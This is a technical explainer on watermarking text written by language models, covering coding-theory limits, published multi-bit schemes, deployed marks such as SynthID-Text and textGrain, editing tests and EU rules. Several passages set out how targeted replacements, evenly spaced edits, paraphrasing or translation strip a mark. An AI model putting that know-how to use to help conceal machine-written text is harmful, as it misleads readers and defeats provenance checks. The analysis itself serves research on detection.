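An adversarial editor can also choose his targets. If he knows which symbols agree with the codeword, he can flip only those. Flipping 10% of the symbols then raises the error rate to 40% instead of 34%, which leaves about 9 bits. Without the key, he can use his own language model to find and replace the least predictable tokens, which carry most of the payload.

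The best known binary codes survive losing up to 41.4% of their symbols, or 124 tokens out of 300, even if the editor knows everything. In this budget, predictability sets a lower limit. At 0.12 bits per token, a 24-bit identifier needs about 202 surviving tokens, so it no longer fits once 98 tokens, or 33%, are gone. This assumes that tokens disappear at random and that a blank marks each gap, which is easier for the decoder than real deletions. Flipping only about 26 symbols at random exhausts the capacity.

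With the ideal embedding at 0.4 bits per token, 60 surviving tokens would be enough, and the editor would reach 41.4% before leaving fewer than that. But if the less likely class had a probability below about 7%, even the ideal embedding would have too little capacity before the editor reached 41.4%.

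## How much payload survives editing in experiments?

The 300-token budget is for a scheme in which each token carries one symbol of a long codeword. Most multi-bit schemes that researchers have tested on edited text count the tokens as votes on the payload bits instead.

### One part of the payload per token

In MPAC, a scheme by Yoo, Ahn and Kwak, a hash of the preceding token picks a position in the payload. The value at that position determines which part of the vocabulary the model favours. The decoder repeats the hash for every token and takes a vote on the value at each payload position. Because the hash depends only on neighbouring text, an insertion or deletion disturbs only nearby votes.

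The votes are spread very unevenly, though. Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text*, point out that "the" makes up 3.4% of the tokens in a large web corpus. Every token that follows "the" votes on the same bit, which gives that bit more than the 3.1% of votes it would get if a 32-bit payload split them evenly. Other bits may get only a few votes or none.

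Qu and colleagues even out the votes by grouping the bits. For a 20-bit payload, their scheme works as follows:

1. The encoder splits the payload into four segments of five bits. A Reed–Solomon code adds two more segments, so the decoder can correct any one wrong segment.
2. A secret table assigns each possible preceding token to one of the six segments, in a way that balances word frequencies.
3. A hash of the key, the preceding token and the segment's value selects half of the vocabulary as a green list, and the program raises the logits of those tokens.
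4. For each segment, the decoder counts how many tokens would be green under each of the 32 possible values and picks the value with the most.

Each of the six segments gets about 33 of the 200 tokens, and each token provides evidence about all five bits of its segment. The decoder tries 32 values per segment instead of about a million messages. Decoding a 32-bit payload took 0.6 seconds, compared with an estimated 8,300 seconds for a scheme that tries every message.

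More redundancy doesn't always help, because extra segments leave fewer tokens for each. With eight segments, the code could correct two wrong segments, but the share of 20-bit messages recovered from unedited text fell from 97.6% to 95.6%. *PURA* (2026) instead places more of the payload where the next token is less predictable.

### Every bit at every token

*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) drops the assignment. For a payload of m bits, the program uses the key and the preceding tokens to give every token in the vocabulary m random coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1. It then favours tokens whose flips match the payload in the most places. If the payload is 010, "stream" with flips 010 gets a larger boost than "river" with flips 011. The decoder looks up the flips of each token in the text and takes a majority vote for each payload bit.

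Every token now votes on every bit, but each vote is less reliable. Suppose the model always chooses between two equally likely tokens and writes 300 of them with a 32-bit payload. If each token votes on one bit, a bit gets about nine votes, each correct 75% of the time. If each token votes on all the bits, a bit gets 300 votes, each correct about 55% of the time. Either way, a bit comes out wrong in 4% to 5% of texts. The second method does better when tokens are assigned to bits unevenly, as they are in real text. Gloaguen and colleagues also offer an encoder that keeps a running tally while the model writes and gives more weight to bits that are behind in the count.

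ArcMark also spreads the whole message over every token. Tests of it went only up to 16 bits because its decoder is too slow for longer payloads.

*WEAVEMARK* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds on BiMark, a scheme that adjusts the token probabilities in ten successive layers, all for the same payload bit. WeaveMark lets the layers carry different bits. The first layer leaves the clearest signal. In one test, its votes were right 72% of the time, compared with 57% for the tenth. WeaveMark therefore uses a keyed shuffle to change which bits get the better layers at each token.

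### Weighing the votes

WeaveMark also protects the payload with an error-correcting code that turns 16 payload bits into 32 codeword bits. Its decoder uses the margin of each bit's vote instead of only the majority, because a vote of 100 to 99 is much weaker evidence than a vote of 100 to 0. For each of the 65,536 codewords, the decoder adds up the margins, counting a margin as negative where the codeword disagrees with the vote, and it returns the codeword with the highest total. Longer payloads use several such blocks, so decoding time grows only in proportion to the payload. For 32-bit payloads in 100 tokens, using the margins raised the share of recovered messages from 37% to 62%.

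*CORE-BREW* ties the codeword to positions in the text. It divides the text into blocks of 63 tokens, each with a codeword that carries seven bits and tolerates 15 wrong symbols. For each token, the program adjusts the logits until the required class of tokens has a total probability of 90%, so that every symbol is about equally reliable. If the next token is too predictable for this, the program skips the adjustment and the decoder ignores that position.

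To allow for insertions and deletions, the detector tries 21 alignments for each block. It also has to run the language model on the received text to find the skipped positions. Edits change the model's predictions, so the detector may skip different positions from the encoder.

### From correct bits to whole messages

Bit accuracy, the share of payload bits that the decoder gets right, can look high when most payloads are lost. In the tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, their scheme still had 70.7% of its bits right after the deletion of 10% of the words. If errors in a 32-bit payload were independent, the chance of getting every bit right would be

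0.707³² ≈ 0.000015,

or about 1 in 66,000. They report that almost no whole message survived. A decoder that guesses every bit at random already has a bit accuracy of 50%. To recover 90% of 32-bit messages, it needs a bit accuracy of 99.7%.

Bit errors are not quite independent, because some texts are harder to mark than others. In tests by Park and colleagues, BiMark correctly recovered 93.2% of the bits of a 32-bit payload from unedited texts. If the errors were independent, 10.5% of the messages would be intact, but the decoder recovered 20.8% of them in full.

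An error-correcting code can reverse the ranking of two schemes. Under the same conditions, WeaveMark's votes were right for only 90.5% of the codeword bits, because the same text had to carry twice as many bits. After error correction, WeaveMark recovered 89.8% of the messages. Every bit of a user identifier matters, so whole-message accuracy is the relevant measure for that use.

### A proven radius of 17 edits

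Qu and colleagues can calculate for each text how many edits its payload will survive. Each pair of neighbouring tokens contributes one vote. Deleting "old" from "the old river" removes the pairs "the old" and "old river" and creates the pair "the river". Any single insertion, deletion or replacement removes at most two pairs and creates at most two, so e edits remove at most 2e original votes and add at most 2e random ones.

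A program then uses the number of green tokens in each segment to compute the probability that more than one segment is decoded incorrectly. The text's radius is the largest number of edits for which this probability stays below one in a thousand. For 20 bits in 200 tokens, the average radius was 17 edits, or 8.5% of the tokens. A replacement counts as one edit here but as two insdel errors, so 17 replacements equal 34 insdel errors.

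The proof treats the lost votes as a random sample and assumes that the editor cannot predict the keyed hash. An editor without the key can still do somewhat better than random edits, because he knows that all tokens after "the" vote on the same segment and can concentrate his edits there.

An editor with the key could destroy the payload with far fewer edits. Suppose 30 of a segment's 33 tokens are green under the true value. The best of the 31 wrong values then typically has about 22 green tokens. The editor can choose replacements that are red under the true value and green under that wrong one. Each narrows the gap by two, so four replacements make the counts equal. The editor has to change the decoded value of two segments, so about eight to ten such replacements could be enough.

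### What the tests on edited text found

Park and colleagues ran the widest range of edits, with at least 3,000 texts of 200 tokens for each setting. The table gives the share of whole messages that WeaveMark recovered:

| Edit | 16 bits, LLaMA-3-8B | 32 bits, LLaMA-3-8B | 16 bits, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 89.8% | 99.0% |
| 10% synonyms | 86.0% | 32.1% | 81.8% |
| 20% synonyms | 44.2% | 2.7% | 40.7% |
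| 10% insertions | – | – | 96.2% |
| 20% insertions | – | – | 84.5% |
| 10% deletions | – | – | 94.7% |
| 20% deletions | – | – | 73.0% |
| Translation into French and back | – | – | 36.6% |

Synonym substitutions did more damage than the same number of deletions, although either edit spoils about three votes when the hash depends on two preceding tokens. This may be because synonyms mostly replace content words, which are less predictable and so carry more of the signal. Doubling the payload to 32 bits made editing far more harmful. It lowered recovery by 7 percentage points in unedited text, but by 54 points at 10% synonym substitution. DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, left 49% of the 16-bit messages readable at a moderate setting that changed both words and their order.

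Longer texts can hold longer payloads. Without edits, WeaveMark recovered 89.3% of 64-bit messages from 500 tokens, compared with 16.7% for the best of the five other schemes tested.

Gloaguen and colleagues had much less success with edited text. They compared their scheme with eight others on payloads of 16, 32 and 64 bits, using Llama-3.1-8B and answers of 250 to 350 tokens to 1,000 questions. For the editing tests, they used 32-bit payloads and settings that hardly affect text quality. The bit accuracies were:

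| Share of words edited | Their scheme, deletions | BiMark, deletions | Their scheme, synonyms | BiMark, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.7% | 66.4% | 70.7% | 66.6% |
| 20% | 63.2% | 60.3% | 64.2% | 61.6% |
| 30% | 57.9% | 56.4% | 59.1% | 58.0% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 52.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% |

After GPT-5-mini paraphrased the texts, all the schemes tested scored close to 50%, the level of random guessing. The researchers' own scheme had no error-correcting code in these tests, although they note that one could be added. They ran the tests in May 2026, before WeaveMark appeared.

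The recovery rate of Qu and colleagues' scheme depends heavily on the strength of the mark. In their own tests on LLaMA-2-7B, with 200-token texts and 20-bit payloads, the decoder recovered 90% of messages after an editor mixed in other text amounting to 10% of the tokens, and about 80% after paraphrasing. With 32-bit payloads, it recovered 94% from unedited text, whereas Park and colleagues recovered only 17% using the same scheme at 32 bits and 200 tokens.

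The first tests added 6 to the logit of every green token, which multiplies its odds by about 400. Park and colleagues added 2, which multiplies them by about 7, and used a different model and more random sampling. The evidence on how a strong mark affects text quality is mixed. The 25 readers in Qu and colleagues' study rated marked and unmarked texts almost equally, at 3.84 and 3.82 out of 5. Park and colleagues found that adding 3 lowered a standard summary-quality score from 30.5 to 27.5.

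*CORE-BREW* reports how often the detector recognizes a marked text. This is easier than recovering a whole payload, since one matching block is enough. On 500-token texts from OPT-1.3B, the detector recognized 94% to 98% of unedited texts, depending on the dataset. It recognized 70% to 72% after 10% synonym substitution, 52.5% after 10% insertions, and 57% to 60% after paraphrasing by DIPPER. The false positive rate stayed below 1%.

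Embedding failures seem to explain much of the loss from synonyms. If each symbol were correct with 90% probability, the chance of a block having more than 15 errors would be less than 0.1%. Randomly replacing 10% of the tokens would raise that chance to only about 1%, and all seven full blocks would almost never fail together. A likely cause of the embedding failures is predictable passages, where the program skips tokens or cannot reach 90%.

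The result for deletions is harder to explain. The detector recognized nearly all texts after 10% random deletions, and on one dataset it recognized more than it did without edits. But at that rate, a block loses about six tokens, and no single shift can align more than part of the block. Around 20 symbols should then be wrong, which is more than the code can correct.

### Why the nearest codeword raises false alarms

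A decoder that always returns the nearest codeword finds a message in every text, marked or not. Giving up when no codeword is close enough helps less than one might expect. The Reed–Solomon code for 20-bit payloads has 32⁴ codewords among 32⁶ possible strings of six segments. Each codeword has 6 · 31 = 186 neighbours that differ in one segment, so the decoder accepts a fraction

187 / 32² ≈ 18%

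of all strings. If unmarked text produced random segments, more than one text in six would appear to contain a valid user identifier.

*CORE-BREW* tested MPAC and the scheme by Qu and colleagues at their default thresholds. Both recognized nearly all marked texts, but at least one also flagged more than 90% of unmarked texts.

*CORE-BREW* follows *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* in accepting a block only if it decodes to the one codeword set by the key and payload. A random 63-bit string differs from a given codeword in at most 15 bits about twice in 100,000 tries. With seven blocks and 21 shifts, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 0.3%. If any of the 128 codewords were accepted, the bound would be 35%. These figures don't include the extra candidates that *CORE-BREW*'s soft decoder tries.

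Under the stricter rule, the detector must be given the expected payload. It can then confirm that a text carries a particular user's mark, but if it tried every possible payload, it would accept any codeword, as the looser rule does.

Gloaguen and colleagues criticize earlier evaluations for measuring accuracy only on texts already known to carry a mark. A decoder can use a checksum inside the payload to reject unmarked text. With k check bits, unmarked text passes with a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ. Limiting false alarms to one in a million takes 20 bits of a 32-bit payload, which leaves 12 bits, enough to identify 4,096 users. The scheme by Gloaguen and colleagues can also test each bit separately and report only the statistically significant ones.

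WeaveMark can reserve some of its layers for a signal that doesn't depend on the message. With two of ten layers reserved, the share of 32-bit messages recovered from 200 unedited tokens fell from 89.8% to 71.2%, but the z-score needed for a 1% false positive rate stayed near 2.3. BiMark, which has to use the most-voted value of each bit, needed 5.55.

### Beside the coding bounds

For each test setting, the greedy procedure gives a number of insertions and deletions that some binary code of the same length and payload can survive, even if the editor knows everything:

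| Scheme and payload | Bits per token | Edits | The edits in insdel errors | Messages recovered | Errors that some binary code survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, 20 bits in 200 tokens | 0.10 | 17 of any kind | 17 to 34 | at least 99.9%, by proof | 19 |
| WeaveMark, 16 bits in 200 tokens | 0.08 | 20 random deletions | 20 | 94.7% | 20 |
| WeaveMark, 16 bits in 200 tokens | 0.08 | 20 synonyms | 40 | 82% to 86% | 20 |
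| WeaveMark, 32 bits in 200 tokens | 0.16 | 20 synonyms | 40 | 32.1% | 17 |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, 32 bits in about 300 tokens | 0.11 | 10% of words deleted | about 30 | almost none | 29 |

The last two columns measure different things. The codes in the last column never fail within their limit, but the count assumes that the model writes the codeword into the text without errors. The experiments include the model's errors, but nearly all of them make the edits at random or with a paraphrasing program. A recovery rate of 95% after 20 random deletions does not rule out a set of 20 deletions that destroys the payload every time. The proof by Qu and colleagues comes closest to a worst-case guarantee, but it covers only editors who don't have the key.

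All the edits in the table are far below the point where a binary code must fail. By the majority argument, a binary code carrying 20 bits in 200 symbols must fail at 91 deletions. The binary limits apply directly to *CORE-BREW*, a two-class scheme. Its code corrects 15 replaced symbols in 63, or 23.8%, just under the 25% ceiling for a decoder that returns one answer without a key. The other schemes compare each token with many different splits of the vocabulary, so their decoders distinguish more than two classes and the binary ceiling does not apply.

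Those schemes take their seeds from the preceding tokens, so evenly spaced replacements can still remove every vote. This requires replacing half of the tokens in Qu and colleagues' scheme and a third in WeaveMark.

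## Do these limits constrain the watermarks now in use?

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024, and a European law has required most large providers to watermark their text since August 2026. As far as outsiders can tell, none of the watermarks now in use carries a payload. The limits on zero-bit watermarks therefore apply to them, but the thresholds for codes with many messages don't.

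### What the providers have deployed

Google has published its method, SynthID-Text, with code. Anthropic explains in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that it chose a version of the same method for its Claude models. New Claude models carry the mark worldwide, and Anthropic is working to add it to older ones.

OpenAI announced a watermarking scheme, textGrain, on October 5, 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to mark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks, and that API customers anywhere can turn the watermark on. Meta has released a scheme called TextSeal, and the French developer Mistral presented its scheme, Keyrings, on December 2 in *Keyrings and TextOrca*.

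OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a mark. Anthropic states that its mark identifies no user, organization or chat. The published version of SynthID-Text is also zero-bit, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026). But the paper points out that a provider could identify customers without putting a message in the text, by giving each customer a different key and checking which key detects the mark. Outsiders can't tell whether a provider does this.

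In Keyrings, the program picks one of several sets of keys at random for each request, so that repeated prompts don't keep producing the same answer. Mistral tested up to 64 sets. If a provider made the small change of assigning those 64 sets to customers instead, the choice of set would carry six bits.

### How SynthID-Text and textGrain choose tokens

SynthID-Text chooses each token by a tournament. In the simplest version, it draws two candidates from the model's distribution and uses a hash of the key and the preceding tokens, usually four, to give each candidate a 0 or a 1. It picks the candidate with the higher number and breaks ties at random.

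The two draws produce the same token with some probability C, and that token has a 1 half the time. If the draws differ, the winner has a 1 unless both candidates have a 0, which makes the probability 3/4. The detector therefore finds a 1 with probability

C/2 + 3(1 − C)/4 = 1/2 + (1 − C)/4,

compared with 1/2 in unmarked text. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, use this formula to show how the signal vanishes as text becomes predictable. Suppose we want to detect 90% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate with a single round. If the model always has sixteen equally likely options, about 60 tokens are enough. With two options at 80% and 20%, we need about 510, and at 99% and 1% about 133,000. The full scheme runs several rounds with more candidates, which strengthens the signal, but each round leaves less choice for the next.

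Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe OpenAI's scheme, which works as follows:

1. A hash of the key and the preceding tokens sorts the vocabulary into groups. It also fills a table with random numbers, one row for each group, and picks a column.
2. The program shifts probability towards the groups with high numbers in that column. Averaged over the columns, every group keeps its original probability.
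3. An "entropy budget" caps the information that the column can give about the group, as a share of the entropy of the model's choice.
4. The program draws a token from the adjusted distribution, keeping the model's own proportions within each group.

The detector rebuilds the table, looks up the number for each token, and adds up the evidence as Aaronson's test for the Gumbel-max watermark does. The budget leaves part of each choice to ordinary chance, so the same prompt can still produce different answers.

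Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that this design is harder to detect in heavily edited or predictable text. In the earlier example of a 10,000-token text with 6% of its scores intact, the best test for Gumbel-max works when the model's most likely token has a probability of at most about 97.5%. For textGrain with a fixed number of columns, no test works above about 84%. The simple sum reaches that limit, so a better detector would not raise it. Adding columns would raise it if the entropy budget is large enough, but each token would take more computation. These results concern growth rates for very long texts and don't show which scheme is better at 400 tokens.

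### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. A zero-bit mark meets this description, since the article does not require an identifier for the user or the model. The technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost, the type of content and the state of the art. The article does not specify how many edits a mark must survive.

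The obligation took effect on August 2, 2026, with a transition period until December 2 for systems already on the market. It does not cover systems that only assist with standard editing and do not change the substance of the user's text.

About 190 organizations have signed the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Signatories must put two layers of marking on images, audio and video, usually signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. They must watermark texts longer than 200 tokens, even though, according to the Code, detection may be less reliable for these than for very long texts.

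A study for the European Commission (2026) defines robustness as a technique's maturity and its resilience to editing. According to Delbianco and colleagues' summary of the Code, providers have to test their marks against word substitution, inserted and deleted characters, paraphrasing, translation cycles and deliberate attacks. Until recognized benchmarks exist, providers can rely on their own documented tests, which the authorities may review.

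The 200-token rule determines when a provider must apply a mark, but after ordinary editing, a text of about that length may be too short for a detector to reach a firm conclusion. Delbianco and colleagues found this in a simulation of a tournament watermark, and they propose that detectors report "inconclusive" in such cases. Google's released detector already has a similar third answer.

### Detection before and after editing

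OpenAI has published the most specific figures on editing, using a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo gives the results by passage length. *"AI가 쓴 글 식별한다"⋯오픈AI, EU 규제 맞춰 워터마크 도입* (정, 2026), a report for the Korean site iNews24, gives the results for synonym substitution.

| Text | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | about 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | about 95% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens, no edits | 92% |
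| Same, 10% of words replaced with synonyms | 66% |
| Same, 25% of words replaced with synonyms | 17% |

The losses look like ordinary dilution of the signal. If we assume all the passages are equally well marked, a detection rate of 92% means that the average score is about 3.7 standard deviations above that of unmarked text. At detection rates of 66% and 17%, it is 2.7 and 1.4 above, so the signal has shrunk to 73% and 37% of its original strength. If every score depended on three consecutive tokens, random replacements would leave 73% and 42% of the signal, or 66% and 32% with four tokens. Synonyms may also do more damage than random edits, as they did in the WeaveMark tests.

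Longer texts could make up for this. By the same estimate, a text with 10% of its words replaced would need about 740 tokens to regain a 92% detection rate, and one with 25% replaced would need about 3,000.

The detector can't distinguish spoiled scores from intact ones, so a calculation that counts only the intact scores is too optimistic. Delbianco and colleagues found that this mistake makes the tolerable rate of substitutions look nearly twice as high as it is.

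None of these edits comes close to a combinatorial limit. A sound zero-bit watermark can in principle survive the replacement of almost half of the symbols even if it distinguishes only two classes of token, and more with a larger alphabet. Replacing a quarter of the words is only half of the lowest limit, yet it defeats the detector five times out of six. Predictable text lowers the limit, but the detection rate at 200 tokens shows that evidence is already scarce before anyone edits the text.

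Published results on editing are less precise for the other schemes. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of its watermark in place and a rewrite of every word to remove it, but gives no rates. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) adds that the mark may go undetected when someone mixes the text with other writing. Meta's TextSeal helps in that situation because it can search for marked passages inside a longer document.

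*ByteMark* (2026) includes a test of SynthID-Text in which a program deleted 15% of the words or inserted random tokens amounting to 15% of the text. The AUC, which is the probability that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, stayed above 0.95. A detector with an AUC of 0.95 can still miss many marked texts. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, it detects only about 50% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate.

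### Misses in text that nobody edited

Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on answers to 500 open-ended questions from two models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector found 39% of the watermarked texts at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. The AUC at full length was 0.78 for one model and 0.82 for the other. These unedited answers were harder to recognize as watermarked than the edited continuations of web text in *ByteMark*.

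This is probably because models tuned to answer questions write more predictably, although the two tests may also have used different settings. The strength of the mark also seems to vary widely between texts. If about 60% of the texts carried a clear mark and the rest almost none, the detector would catch about 60% and the AUC would be about 0.8, close to what Nemecek and colleagues measured.

Something similar may hold for textGrain. If all psychology passages were equally well marked, a detection rate of 80% at 200 tokens would imply about 98% at 400. OpenAI reports 95%, so some passages probably contain little signal even at 400 tokens. OpenAI also reports much lower rates for mathematics.

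Watermarking computer code is harder still. In the tests by Nemecek and colleagues, the AUC for code was 0.55 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, and many programs were short. An error-correcting code can't help, because the model had almost no choices that could carry a signal.

These tests used small open models, a simple detector and the setting that leaves each answer's distribution unchanged. Google's and Anthropic's systems may do better, but neither company has disclosed its full configuration.

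Mistral reports much higher detection rates for Keyrings, from 91% to 95% at 256 tokens with a false positive target of 0.1%. In its comparison, Keyrings outperformed SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal at a similar loss of variety between answers. In OpenAI's comparison, textGrain matched or outperformed the other approaches tested, including SynthID-Text. Each developer chose its own texts and settings, and there is no common test that could rank the watermarks.

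### How many edits a paraphrase makes

Measured as edit distance, a paraphrase is far more drastic than the edits in OpenAI's test. A made-up sentence shows the scale:

"The old bridge across the river closed last winter because engineers found cracks in its supports."

A copy-editor might change "across" to "over" and "because" to "after". A paraphrase might read, "Last winter, engineers discovered cracks in the supports of the old river bridge, so it closed." A German translation would be "Die alte Brücke über den Fluss wurde letzten Winter gesperrt, weil Ingenieure Risse in den Pfeilern fanden."

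The table compares the three versions with the original, counting each word as one token:

| Version | Words kept in order, of 16 | Insdel errors | Intact word pairs, of 15 | Intact five-word runs, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-edited | 14 | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Paraphrased | 6 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Translated | 2 | 29 | 0 | 0 |

The paraphrase takes 20 insertions and deletions, or 125% of the sentence's length. For a two-class scheme with random-looking codewords, an editor who chooses the edits well needs only between 35% and 42% to reach an unrelated string. The translation keeps only "winter" and "in", which are spelled the same in both languages.

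The last two columns show which scores would survive if the watermark took its seed from the preceding tokens. With a one-token seed, three of the paraphrase's scores would survive, including the one for "the old", a pair that moved to another part of the sentence. With a four-token seed, as in SynthID-Text, none would survive. If a whole text kept a fifth of its scores, it would have to be 25 times as long as an unedited text to reach the same green-list score.

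Real paraphrases vary widely, and a light one may leave many phrases unchanged. Translation into another language and back can restore some of the original wording. In the WeaveMark tests, about a third of the 16-bit messages survived a round trip through French. One-way translation leaves hardly any of the original tokens.

### Why edit distance does not capture meaning

A guarantee based on edit distance covers every text within a certain number of edits of the original, regardless of meaning. Replacing three words turns the example into "The old bridge across the river reopened last summer because engineers repaired cracks in its supports." This counts as six insdel errors, though the new sentence describes the opposite event. The faithful paraphrase is more than three times as far from the original.

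A guarantee that tolerated enough edits to cover every faithful paraphrase would also cover a vast number of texts unrelated to the original, and a sound detector has to reject nearly all of those. Better codes can bring the number of tolerated edits closer to the limit, but they can't make edit distance measure similarity in meaning.

Some watermarks therefore take part of their signal from the meaning of the text. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) adds to SynthID-Text a component that steers the model according to the meaning of the preceding passage. A paraphrase changes this component's signal less than it changes the exact words. Across four types of attack, the added component raised the average F1 score, which reflects both missed marks and false alarms, by 11.1% compared with SynthID-Text alone. This kind of robustness depends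 on how well a program can recognize that two passages mean the same thing, which coding theory does not address.

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that no watermark can withstand every efficient editor who can judge the quality of a text and make random changes that preserve that quality. Delbianco and colleagues discuss this result.

A separate argument, by Sadasivan and colleagues, concerns statistics. Let d be the total variation distance between machine text and human text, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Every detector then has

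AUC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2.

If rewriting brings marked text so close to human text that d is 0.1, no detector can exceed 0.595. A watermark increases d and rewriting reduces it, so we can't predict from the formula alone how well a particular watermark will do.

### Which limit comes first?

For the marks now in use, the answer depends on what happens to the text:

| Change | Compared with the combinatorial ceiling | Scores left with a four-token seed | What limits detection |
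|---|---|---|---|
| None | no errors from editing | 100% | predictable or short text |
| 10% of tokens replaced at random | at most a fifth of it | 59% | too little text for the weakened signal |
| 25% of tokens replaced at random | at most half of it | 24% | the seed windows, together with length |
| Paraphrase, as in the example | above it for up to ten classes | 0% | few of the original word sequences remain |
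| Translation, as in the example | above it for up to ten classes | 0% | almost none of the original words remain |

The first two rows of edits use the ceiling for replaced symbols, which is lowest for two classes. The last two rows use the ceiling for insertions and deletions, which is about 198% of the text's length with 50,000 classes. In theory, a mark could then survive even the translation, but the model would have to choose almost freely among 50,000 tokens at every step, which no meaningful text allows.

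An editor could defeat a watermark with a four-token seed by replacing only 20% of the tokens, if the replacements were evenly spaced. The watermark would fail before the edits reached the coding-theory limit. Shorter seeds or a better code would help against this kind of editing, but not against someone who rewrites the whole text.

### What a removable mark is good for

Many users objected that anyone could remove Anthropic's watermark, which would make it useless. OpenAI raised a similar concern in 2024 when it explained why it hadn't released a text watermark it had built. The figures for textGrain support this view, since changing a quarter of the words is enough to hide most marked texts of 400 tokens from the detector. A language model can make far greater changes in seconds, and Zhang and colleagues' theorem suggests that better engineering won't solve the problem in general. The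 people with the strongest reasons to hide their use of AI are also the most likely to rewrite the text.

But the theorem covers only editors with the abilities it assumes, and it doesn't show that removal is always easy. Editing that would hide the mark in a short text may leave enough phrases intact in a long one to detect it. Nemecek and colleagues conclude from the published tests that such marks mostly survive light edits, but that paraphrasing substantially weakens them.

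Golowich and Moitra have a more modest aim, which is to protect watermarks against changes that take little effort. Many people copy a chatbot's answer unchanged or polish a few sentences, with no wish to deceive anyone. On OpenAI's figures, a 400-word text with 40 words replaced would still be detected about two times in three, if each word is one token. The case for this aim is weaker than it once was, because edit distance no longer reflects effort now that asking a model for a complete rewrite takes less work than finding 40 synonyms by hand.

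If the second model also watermarks its output, the rewrite will carry that model's mark instead of the original one. Anthropic notes that a translation by Claude carries Claude's mark, since Claude chooses every word. A reader would then need access to detectors from several providers, and the Code of Practice requires watermark detection to be interoperable by February 2, 2027. People could still evade detection by rewriting text with a model that has no watermark.

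The developers argue for limited use. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. Anthropic stresses that a mark shows only that Claude was probably involved, not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. It also argues that text may no longer count as AI-generated after a complete rewrite. That argument is persuasive if a person does the rewriting, but much less so if another model does.

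Even a limited watermark may be better than the alternatives. In a blog post, Sean Goedecke argues that if a provider instead checked how well its models predict a given text, it would flag too many people whose writing happens to resemble the models' output, because a model can produce far more texts than a watermark would allow. A person is much less likely to match a watermark's secret key by accident. Running every model on every text would also be very expensive.

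A positive result is less reliable when the detector misses more marked texts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 essays contain a watermark and the false positive rate is 1%. If the detector finds 95% of the marked essays, it flags 95 of them and 9 unmarked ones, so about one flag in twelve is wrong. If editing has reduced detection to 17%, it flags 17 marked essays and the same 9 unmarked ones, so about one flag in three is wrong. A negative result then means little, since 83 marked essays also pass.

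OpenAI gives the detector only to approved researchers and expert organizations, citing both kinds of error as its reason. The Code permits such restrictions for free-form text. These restrictions also make it harder for an editor to test which changes remove the mark, but they leave most readers unable to check a text. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reports that Scott Aaronson, who designed OpenAI's earlier watermark, is glad that the law passed but disappointed that the public still has no effective detection tools.
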